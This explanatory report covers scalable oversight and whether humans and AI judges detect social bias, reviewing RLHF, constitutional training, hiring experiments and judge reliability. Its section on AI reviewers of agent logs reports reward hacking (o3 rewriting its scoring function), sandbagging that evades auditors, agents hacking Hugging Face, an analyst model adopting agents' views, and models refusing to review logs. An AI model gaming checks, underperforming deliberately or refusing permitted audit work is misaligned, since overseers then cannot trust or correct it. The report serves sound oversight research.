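# Using AI systems to oversee one another, and whether they can detect social bias that humans miss

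## What scalable oversight and social bias mean

Scalable oversight is a set of methods for supervising artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliably when they produce more work, or harder work, than people can check unaided. Most of these methods use other AI systems to grade, criticise or question the system being supervised. Supervisors hope to catch many kinds of fault this way, including social bias, which is a systematic difference in how a system treats or describes people from different social groups that the task does not justify. Social bias is difficult for these methods to handle because the people in charge of the checking may share the system's bias.

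Scalable oversight has two common definitions, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents both. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used the term for the problem of making good use of human oversight during training when people have too little time to provide much of it. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) uses it for the problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires, so that people may still get the answer wrong even with all the time they want.

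In this report, the overseen model is the system whose outputs someone checks or rewards. An overseer is any person or AI system that does the checking, and the judge is the overseer that gives the final verdict or score.

### Training on human ratings

After its first stage of training, a language model does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large model that receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies the name, then continues with fragments of web text about executive orders and calendars. Developers turn such a model into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides into three steps. First, people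 compare outputs and mark the ones they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, on those choices so that it can score outputs that no person has rated. Finally, they adjust the original model so that its outputs score higher, often with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern for training models on human feedback. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors, whose rankings of outputs on about 33,000 prompts trained the reward model. The contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. With an instruction to be respectful, the new models produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but they did not do significantly better on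 two standard datasets for social bias. The models are old and two datasets are few, but the result shows that training on human ratings can make a model much more pleasing to its raters while leaving its biases about the same.

The reward model learns what people approve of, which is not always what is good. As a result, the overseen model is not penalized for faults that raters overlook and is rewarded for faults that they like.

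Volume is the simplest reason raters overlook things. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its products had more than a billion active users, according to CTV News, and no workforce could read what those users receive. Price is another reason. Lambert puts a single human preference judgement at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and a judgement from a leading AI model at under one cent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind document, argues that careful human oversight of every action will be too expensive for very powerful models. Checking only some actions may prevent harm in the average case, but it can miss rare and serious failures.

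A separate problem is that some AI behavior is hard for people to judge, and spending more money does not fix this. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which raters judged a robot hand from flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to move into the raters' line of sight instead, where they could not tell the difference. In another experiment, people with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model.

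Raters also make systematic errors, meaning mistakes that lean in one direction. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of these errors. Averaging ratings from many people tends to cancel out random mistakes but not systematic ones, and Casper and colleagues point out that different raters can make the same mistakes.

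### Letting AI systems help with the checking

The common idea behind the proposed remedies, as UK AISI puts it, is to reduce a hard judgement to an easier one that people can make reliably. The main forms are these:

- An AI judge scores an output, or picks the better of two, in place of a person. When the scores go on to train a model, the procedure is AI feedback, or RLAIF.
- A critique is a written account of an output's faults, which a model produces to help a judge.
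- In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, and each earns its reward by winning.
- Recursive evaluation breaks a hard judgement into easier questions that AI assistants help to answer, repeatedly if need be.
- A test on paired inputs gives a model two inputs that differ in one cue, such as a name, and compares the results.

Scalable oversight methods differ in how much they leave to people. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that debate still asks a person to weigh competing explanations, whereas recursive reward modelling, one version of recursive evaluation, gives parts of the judgement to trained models. An AI judge can remove the person from individual decisions.

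Early evidence suggests that help of this sort can work. In Anthropic's 2022 experiment, people who answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it. However, the questions came from two tests with answer keys, which rarely exist for social bias.

How widely scalable oversight is used depends on which methods are counted. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. That may be true of debate and related, more elaborate protocols, but it is hardly true of AI judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes such judges as widely deployed, and Lambert reports that Anthropic trains its Claude models with AI feedback guided by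 written principles. The Google DeepMind document cautions that cheap judges will typically be weaker than the systems they oversee.

### Social bias and measured disparity

UK AISI's account of the supervision problem assumes that every output has a true quality that people could in theory know. This assumption is harder to accept for social bias, because people disagree about which differences between groups are wrong. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) defines social bias as "disparate treatment or outcomes between social groups" that arise from historical and structural inequalities of power, and calls the term subjective and normative. It separates allocational harms, such as discrimination over a job or a loan, from representational harms, such as stereotypes, derogatory language and treating one group as the norm.

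*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many never explained why the behaviour in question was harmful, or to whom. Thirty of the papers gave allocational harms as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them.

It helps, then, to have a name for the part that needs no moral argument. A measured disparity is a systematic difference in outputs linked to an attribute, before anyone decides whether it is unfair. Gallegos and colleagues supply a convenient notation. Let M be a statistic, for instance the share of applicants that a model selects, and let G and G′ be two social groups. Their condition for group fairness is

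|M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. The left-hand side is a measured disparity. Arithmetic settles how large it is, but somebody has to choose M and ε, and somebody has to decide whether the task justifies the difference.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether to interview candidates, given a résumé and a job description. One model, QwQ-32B, said yes about 4 percentage points more often when the résumé showed stronger Spanish. That preference may be sensible if the job involves Spanish-speaking customers, but if the job has no use for Spanish, the skill is at best irrelevant and may stand in for ethnicity. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions and leave the question of unfairness to a later audit.

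*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) uses a different definition, under which a model is socially biased whenever its response varies with signs of group membership, and fairness is a separate question. This makes testing easier because nobody has to settle a moral dispute first. Outside finance, however, the same rule would label a medical model biased for raising pregnancy only with women. In this report's terms, such a test detects a measured disparity, and establishing social bias requires a further step.

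Equal figures do not show that a model is unbiased either. Gallegos and colleagues observe that a system can satisfy the condition for each group and still violate it for people who belong to two groups. For example, a model might select men and women at the same rate, and every ethnic group at the same rate, but still reject too many women from one ethnic group.

Much of the literature on AI judges also uses "bias" for habits unrelated to social groups. Position bias is a tendency to favour the answer in a particular place, and verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers whatever their content. Norman and colleagues measured both in 21 judges. On a scale where 0 is an even split and 0.5 means that one position always wins, position bias ranged from 0.002 to 0.192. The correlation between length and verdict stayed below 0.011 for every judge, which suggests very little verbosity bias.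 *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI judges, reports a clearer preference for length. When human raters called a tie and the AI judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. Both results may be right, since the studies used different judges and measures. Length could matter little when one answer is plainly better but still decide the verdict when the answers are otherwise close.

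"Bias" also has a statistical meaning, which is consistent error. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are "high-noise and low-bias", while AI preference data are low-noise and high-bias. He means that human ratings vary randomly while AI ratings err consistently, not that human raters are free of prejudice.

### Three ways a bias escapes the overseer

Suppose a company uses one AI model to handle job applications. The model reads each résumé, decides whom to interview and writes a reply to every applicant. Reviewers at the company check the model's work.

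AI replies occasionally contain an ethnic slur. Any reviewer who read one of these replies would object at once, but reviewers read only a small share of all replies. If ten replies in a million contain a slur, and reviewers read a random 1% of the million, they have only about a one in ten chance of seeing even one slur. An AI judge could read all million replies for under $10,000 at Lambert's prices, while human judgements would cost $1 million or more.

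A model might select 50% of the applicants from one group for interview and 46% of equally qualified applicants from another. This is an aggregate bias, visible only when someone compares many outputs. With a thousand applicants from each group, the difference is 40 interviews, yet a reviewer reading files one at a time may find a plausible reason for every rejection. The hiring gaps that Arcuschin and colleagues report are similar in size, mostly between 3 and 5 percentage points, and the models seldom cited the attribute in question as a reason for the decision. The gender and race gaps in that experiment all favoured women and Black candidates, so an overseer who looked only for bias against those groups would have missed them.

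The model also marks applicants down when their writing does not sound "professional". The reviewers hold the same standard, so they agree with the model's reason when they read it alongside the application. This is a shared bias, in which the overseer inspects the biased output and approves it. Blodgett and colleagues explain how such a standard can reflect a social hierarchy. People regard some varieties of a language as correct or prestigious and others as uneducated, and beliefs about a variety often turn into beliefs about its speakers. A reviewer can therefore penalise a group of applicants while believing they are judging only the prose.

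Something similar may already happen during training. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) gave 17 reward models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in mainstream American English and one in African American Language, which many Black Americans speak. When the pairs were machine-translated, all 17 models scored the mainstream version higher on average. The models also agreed with human preferences less often when the texts were in African American Language, by 4 percentage points on average. The evidence from pairs written by people is weaker, because only six of the 17 models favoured the mainstream version. Some of the effect in the translated pairs may come from the translations themselves, which speakers of African American Language had rated only moderately natural in earlier work. Even so, a company that used one of the models that favoured mainstream English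 to check its reviewers' judgments of "professional" writing could mistake the model's agreement with them for confirmation.

Reviewers can find the slur by reading and the gap by counting, but more reading will not expose the standard of writing to people who accept it. Counting might show that one group loses more interviews because of the standard, but the reviewers could still reply that the difference is deserved. The following sections test each technique against all three cases.

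## What human overseers fail to notice

Lawmakers and employers rely on people to catch biased AI. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight partly to protect fundamental rights. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only 21% of companies rejected job applicants without human review. Experiments on what people notice give little reason to trust this safeguard, though most tested members of the public.

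### Skewed training data

In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar tested whether ordinary people can recognise bias in the examples an AI system learns from. They built 12 versions of a prototype that classifies facial expressions and ran three online experiments with 769 people in total. Participants looked at training photographs and said whether they thought the system treated every racial group equally.

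In the first experiment, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. A system trained on such pictures could learn to use race to predict emotion. The second experiment left a group out, for instance by showing only white faces in both categories. The third used five sets of pictures: happy white and sad Black faces, the reverse, all white faces, all Black faces, and a set in which race and emotion were unrelated. *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, Penn State's account of the research, reports that most participants across the three experiments noticed no bias.

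People began to suspect bias when they saw the system perform badly for one group, for example by misreading Black faces while classifying white faces correctly. They then judged the system by its errors and ignored the training pictures. In the third experiment, which had equal numbers of Black and white participants, the Black participants were more likely to notice a problem, often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

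In an interview with Rogers for *PSU study*, a local newspaper article, Sundar says participants thought the system was only telling happy faces from sad ones, so they gave no thought to race. He attributes this to a "machine heuristic", the belief that machines are objective and do not make mistakes. Even after seeing the system misread a Black face, many people still considered it a one-time failure.

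The skewed photographs resemble an aggregate bias, although the pattern was in the training data, not the system's outputs. No single picture was wrong, since a photograph of a smiling white man is a correct example of a smiling face. Counting the faces by race would have taken seconds, but most participants apparently never thought to do it. Those who dismissed an error as a one-time failure made a similar mistake by not asking whether errors affected one group more often.

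Some participants may have seen the skew without knowing it mattered. A person who does not know how AI systems learn could notice that all the sad faces were Black and still say the system treated everyone equally. The experiments are therefore better evidence of whether people infer bias from training data than of whether they can see a pattern.

### Biased recommendations in hiring

Wilson and colleagues, at the University of Washington and Indiana University, studied people who make decisions with advice from a biased AI system. They asked 528 people in the United States to choose candidates for 16 jobs, half of them high-status, such as sales engineer, and half low-status, such as housekeeper. For each job, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic).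 For these four, the researchers used work histories that earlier raters had judged similar in quality. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. Participants who rejected him had to pick two candidates from one racial group and one from the other, so the researchers could count how often white candidates were in the majority.

Participants made their first choice without AI, then three more with recommendations from a simulated AI system. A neutral version recommended one candidate from each group. A severely biased version recommended both candidates from one group and none from the other. To make the moderate bias realistic, the researchers ran résumés through three real language models and copied the rates at which the models favored white candidates. They also tested the same rates with the direction of the bias reversed.

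The table compares the AI system's recommendations with the choices people made. Each figure is the share that favoured white candidates.

| Type of recommendation | AI, high-status jobs | People, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | People, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
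| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Moderate bias for non-white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias for non-white candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Without AI, people's choices for high-status jobs were almost evenly split. Their choices for low-status jobs look less even, but did not differ significantly from those made with neutral recommendations. When the AI system was moderately biased, people's choices closely matched its preferences, with no significant difference, whichever group it favoured. When the bias was severe, people showed some resistance but still went along with it between 85% and 91% of the time.

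The moderate condition is a clear case of aggregate bias. The four serious candidates were about equally qualified, so any single choice was defensible, and the preference appeared only over many choices. The bias does not appear to be shared, because the same people showed no clear racial preference when they worked alone. Severe bias was easier to see because every recommended candidate in a trial came from the same group, which may explain the resistance to it.

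A low opinion of the AI system only partly protected participants from its bias. Among those who said its recommendations had not been important to their decisions, severe bias that matched common American stereotypes about race and status shifted choices by only 4% on average from what people chose without AI. The shift was 49.3% when equally severe bias ran against the stereotypes. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people are better at resisting a prejudice they have heard of. Such reviewers could miss the gaps that Arcuschin and colleagues measured, which favoured women and Black candidates.

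Wilson and colleagues also gave everyone an implicit association test, either before or after the hiring task. The test compares how quickly people sort words and pictures when, for example, white faces share a key with high-status words and when they share one with low-status words. Employers already use such tests in bias training. For high-status jobs, people who took the test first were about 13% more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates. The University of Washington reported this as a 13% drop in bias, but the statistics don't support a claim that strong. Task order had a significant overall effect that depended on the status of the job, but no individual comparison was significant. People's test scores also did not predict their choices, so any benefit may come from being reminded about stereotypes rather than from the test itself.

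### Checking an answer one already believes

Two cognitive biases could produce this kind of deference. Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is right and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people extracted greenhouse gas figures from company reports with the help of AI suggestions, and they corrected the AI less often when a correction took extra work. The task didn't involve social groups, but a reviewer with thousands of replies to check has the same reason to let problems pass. The finding is therefore relevant to bias that goes unnoticed because nobody reads the output carefully.

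*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) looked for both habits in people who evaluate AI answers. It began by reanalysing Anthropic's 2022 experiment with the unreliable assistant. Anthropic's researchers had suggested that cross-examining the assistant helped people outperform it. But on the test of factual knowledge, people who reached the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who reached the wrong one. People who sent no messages did best. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

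Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This can look like successful oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the others, for a score of 55%. Suppose also that the model gets 70% right, whether or not the person knows the answer. By relying on the model only when they would otherwise guess, the person scores

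0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.82,

or 82%, without ever judging whether the model's reasoning is sound. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything that the person knows. The reanalysis does not prove that participants worked this way, because harder questions would also lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers. Nor does it explain the gains on Anthropic's other test, which was about long stories, where the number of messages made no difference.

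For their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few participants would know: contract law, evidence law, surgery or medicine, and Lojban, an artificial language. In the preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions. They could chat with GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model that got 75% of such questions right by itself. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. People who only chatted got 69% right, significantly worse than the model alone. People who also read the arguments got 73%, not significantly different from the model's score. Overall, the arguments did not significantly improve people's accuracy.

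In an extended version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues report that when the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than people who had not. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs repeating. People who had read both arguments also moved less towards the model's answer in general. Because the model was usually right, trusting it less made their confidence match the correct answers less well.

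The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers each worked through 48 questions. They estimated how likely each answer was, saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to consider looking into. The lists did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. In both groups, participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after their research even when the answer was wrong, though by less. One participant accepted a wrong answer after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

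The lists may have made no difference because they were poor. Experts reviewed the suggestions for questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly and judged that only 39% would steer a non-expert towards the right answer. Seeing the AI's answer may not have helped either. In a small comparison group, ten people who used only web searches also averaged 73%, and the best two scored higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment.

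None of these questions concerned social bias, and all of them had right answers. The findings are most relevant to shared bias, because the participants inspected the answers and still accepted wrong ones. Recchia's participants had believed the model's answer for only a few minutes, yet research tended to strengthen that belief. A reviewer with a long-held idea of what "professional" writing sounds like will probably find that idea even easier to confirm, and can't look up the right answer online. This last point is an inference, since Recchia and colleagues did not test beliefs about social groups.

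### Professionals and trained auditors

The closest evidence on professionals comes from the European Commission's research centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some had no AI advice, while others had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" system that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

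Participants followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, but followed neither very often. Even when a system graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The advice still changed the outcome. Professionals without AI favoured women, those with the fair system showed no gender preference, and those with the generic system favoured men.

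The participants also had their own biases. Germans said they preferred German applicants and Italians preferred Italians, and the fair system did not remove this bias. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Money may also have encouraged this in the experiment, because participants' pay depended on how their chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned more by following either system. The researchers had told participants about the bias, but knowing about it did not lead them to correct it.

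Evidence about judges is similarly mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI advice in the courts, describes one study in which judges followed a risk-assessment tool 70% of the time, and others in which people frequently overrode AI recommendations. Overriding the advice does not always improve decisions. The review also reports longer sentences for Black convicts, so judges' own prejudice may explain some of their departures from the advice.

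Warning people about possible bias as they make a decision might help. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 non-experts to make parole decisions. Participants showed less sex and ethnic bias when they had balanced AI recommendations and a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias than when they decided alone. The balanced recommendations may account for most of this, because adding the chart made only a marginal difference. The researchers generated the bias figures at random, so the experiment tested how people respond to a warning, not whether they can find bias themselves.

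None of these studies tested trained auditors, whose job is to search for bias with suitable tools and enough time. Wilson and colleagues hid the purpose of their experiment, so they did not tell participants to look for bias. Hiring experience did not predict who resisted the AI, but few employers would count it as training in auditing AI systems. Recchia and colleagues say expert judges might show less confirmation bias. The professionals in Gaudeul's study knew their fields but asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

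An auditor could also tabulate decisions by group, which these participants mostly could not do. Among 50 recommendations from the moderately biased system for high-status jobs, about 37 would go to white candidates, compared with the 25 expected from an unbiased system. If the recommendations were independent, an unbiased system would favour white candidates that heavily less than once in a thousand times. Smaller gaps require far more data. An auditor would need about 2,400 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between selection rates of 50% and 46% at the usual 5% significance level. These calculations apply to aggregate bias. They do not show whether training helps auditors question a standard that they themselves hold, and none of these experiments tested that.

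## One AI system grading or reviewing another

Human reviewers cannot find bias in outputs they never read, and the simplest remedy is to have a second AI system read them. This overseer receives an output, written instructions on what counts as a fault, and usually the request that prompted the output. It returns a score, label or critique, which a person can act on or a training process can use as a reward.

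*DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) used one AI system to check another's replies for social bias in conversations. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, played a user and steered each conversation towards a stereotype, such as the idea that women are emotional, without stating it. A separate copy of GPT-4o mini judged every reply from the model under test. The judge received the user's message, the stereotype and a definition of bias, and answered yes or no with a short reason. Under the definition, a reply is biased if it endorses a stereotype or merely treats one as normal, but not if it mentions a stereotype in order to reject it.

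All six models tested gave some biased replies. In ten-turn conversations, some gave their first biased reply after the fifth turn, so a reviewer who read only the opening exchanges would have missed it. However, the judge knew which stereotype to look for, information that an overseer in ordinary use would lack.

### Training against written principles

*Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a training method that uses AI grading and a written list of principles, called a constitution. In the first stage, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model gives two answers to each request, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, in place of the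 human ratings of harmlessness in RLHF.

Other researchers have used models to write critiques that help people evaluate work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Their models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a model reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone. A false statement or a bug is easier to confirm than a stereotype, so these results may not carry over to social bias.

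*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written principles are easier for the public to understand and debate than the private choices of paid raters. They also let researchers test whether some principles produce more bias than others. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and Siddarth (2024) trained one model on principles gathered from the public and compared it with a model trained on a developer's own principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness.

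Since both models learned from written principles, the experiment is evidence that the choice of principles matters. It does not show how much bias either model would have had without that training. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* also points out that the public process is a kind of majority rule. If most participants accept a prejudice against a minority, they have no reason to propose a principle against it.

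A good result on one test of bias may not hold on another. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave seven models about 45,000 prompts covering nine kinds of bias, including caste, accent and religion. Of the prompts it answered, Claude Haiku 4.5 made the stereotypical choice on 16% when asked which of two sentences about different groups was more plausible, 87% when asked to complete a sentence about a group, and 99% when asked which group fitted a description of a person.

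Kumar and colleagues conclude that safety training teaches models to avoid stereotypes when a question looks like a test of bias, but leaves the underlying associations in place. Their figures support the simpler claim that measured bias depends on the task. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, averaged 0.85 on the two most obvious tests of bias and 0.47 on the four least obvious, whereas their explanation implies that it should show less bias on the obvious tests. The plausibility test always put the stereotypical sentence first, so a model that tends to pick the second sentence would look fair. The fill-in-the-blank prompts asked for the most "logical" group, so a model could report a stereotype without endorsing it. The study also did not include versions of the same models without safety training, so it cannot isolate the training's effect.

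On fill-in-the-blank prompts about caste, the models refused 8.7% of the time when the description was insulting and 1.0% when it was flattering. They more readily linked Brahmins with purity than they linked Chamars, a caste long treated as untouchable, with pollution. A judge whose written principles mention only insults would probably let the flattering descriptions pass, though they express the same hierarchy as the insulting ones.

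### Agreement between AI judges and people

Researchers usually validate an AI judge by comparing its labels with those of human annotators. The raw percentage of matching labels can mislead, because two annotators who label at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

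Kumar and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to label stereotypes in three of their tasks, and two of the authors labelled 150 of the same responses. Hida and colleagues had three authors label 125 replies and compared the majority label with the AI judge's. They measured agreement with a different statistic, Gwet's AC1, because biased replies were much rarer than unbiased ones.

| Material judged | Statistic | AI judge with people | People with each other |
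|---|---|---|---|
| Completed sentences (Kumar) | Kappa | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Assignment of people to roles (Kumar) | Kappa | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Longer texts (Kumar) | Kappa | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Replies in conversation (Hida) | AC1 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The judges agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other, but the two statistics, kappa and AC1, are not comparable, and neither measures the share of biased outputs that a judge catches. If a person and a judge each label 5% of outputs as biased and agree on 95% of all outputs, kappa is 0.47 and AC1 is 0.94, even though the judge flagged only half of the outputs the person flagged. An auditor therefore needs the detection rate as well as the agreement figure.

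Both samples were small, and the annotators were authors who knew exactly what their definitions meant. Outside annotators might agree less with the judge and with one another. When Kumar and colleagues ran 200 responses through the judge a second time, 12 stereotype labels changed, mostly on longer, borderline texts. Agreement between people and judges is also a limited test because both may overlook the same biases.

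### Typos and informal spelling

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, September 2026), a study of messy text, found a more specific weakness. The researchers started with 3,822 responses to questions that invite a stereotype. In one question, two employees work a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the responder has to say which of them "lacked the stamina". Four AI judges each decided whether a response favoured one of the two named people or neither. The researchers counted a verdict that it favoured either person as a finding of bias.

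Ryu and colleagues then added errors to the responses and asked the same judges again. One program misspelled about 30% of the words with three or more letters, which they consider close to ordinary user writing. Another combined typos, informal spellings such as "u" for "you", and missing punctuation. The table shows how many verdicts changed between neutral and biased.

| Judge | Typos: neutral to biased | Typos: biased to neutral | All errors: neutral to biased | All errors: biased to neutral |
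|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 | 288 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 | 178 | 19 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 | 36 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 | 28 | 38 |

Llama had rated about 2,100 of the clean responses neutral, so typos alone changed roughly 11% of its neutral verdicts to biased. For GPT-5.4 the share was under 2%, and its verdicts did not change significantly more often in one direction than the other. The problem therefore mainly affects small or old judges, which are also the cheapest to run on millions of outputs.

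Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge has to understand a whole response to call it neutral, but can call it biased based on one fragment that is still readable. They did not check whether the person a judge picked was the one the stereotype would target. A judge may simply have matched a misspelled name to one of the two options. They also did not have people confirm that the misspelled responses kept their meaning. The results show that weak judges are less likely to return a neutral verdict when text is messy, but they do not prove that every new finding of bias was false.

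The researchers also tried sentence endings from other varieties of English, such as "lah" from Singapore and "yaar" from India. These changed about as many verdicts as social-media endings like "lol". A weak judge might therefore report more bias in text by people who do not write standard English, although the experiment included no text in a real dialect. This risk is greatest when a judge reads users' posts or outputs that imitate them, since most AI replies contain few typos.

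### AI reviewers of agent logs

Developers now also use AI overseers to investigate agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. An agent's log records its actions and sometimes its written reasoning, and can be far too long for a person to read. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, report that leading developers increasingly rely on AI auditors when evaluating models before release.

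The best evidence on how much these reviewers catch is about cheating and deliberate underperformance, not social bias. *MALT* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is a collection of 10,919 agent logs, and people reviewed 2,690 of them. Some logs contain reward hacking, in which an agent cheats by exploiting how a task is scored, and others contain sandbagging, in which it deliberately performs badly.

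In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated METR's tests in October 2026 with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that an auditor wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless logs, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Every auditor caught a case in which OpenAI's o3 model had rewritten the function that scored its work so that the work would always pass. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to review any of the logs when given METR's prompt.

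Even the strongest auditors missed about a fifth of the sandbagging. METR's earlier analysis suggests this is because an agent that fails on purpose can produce work that looks like an honest failure, whereas cheating has to appear in what the agent does, for instance in its code. Auditors detected sandbagging much better when they could read the agent's reasoning, but this made little difference for reward hacking. METR believes some sandbagging cannot be detected from a log.

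Real sandbagging may be harder to catch than these figures suggest. METR searched its existing logs for deliberate underperformance and found none, so it created examples by instructing a model to sabotage tasks and then editing the instructions out of the model's reasoning. METR says many of these examples are obvious. A hiring model that gives plausible reasons for rejecting people from one group is closer to the hard cases, because each log may look normal on its own.

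*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 2026) reports on OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The agents left about 1,300 logs, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis, although METR had reason to worry about the AI systems it used.

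Hall and Thompson quote the investigators' warnings about their findings. The investigators called their AI analysts "often-unreliable" and said the analysts might have made errors that nobody caught. They said the analysts' biases had probably influenced their own impressions, and that they had no adequate protection against an analyst that tried to deceive them. One analyst, GPT-5.6 Sol, would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose log it was reading. A reviewer that did this would be ill-suited to questioning a hiring model's reasons for rejecting someone.

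### The cost of false alarms

A false-positive rate of 5% sounds low, but most flags will be wrong if bias is rare. Suppose a judge reads 100,000 outputs, of which 1%, or 1,000, are biased. Suppose also that it catches 80% of biased outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, as the best auditors did with sandbagging. It flags 800 biased outputs and 4,950 harmless ones, and misses 200. If π is the share of outputs that are biased, t the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

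πt / (πt + (1 − π)f) = 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0495) ≈ 0.14.

Only about one in seven flags is correct. The next table holds the detection rate at 80% and lowers the false-positive rate. This assumption favors the judge, because lowering the false-positive rate usually lowers the detection rate too.

| False-positive rate | Biased outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
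|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 1% | 800 | 990 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 99 | 89% |

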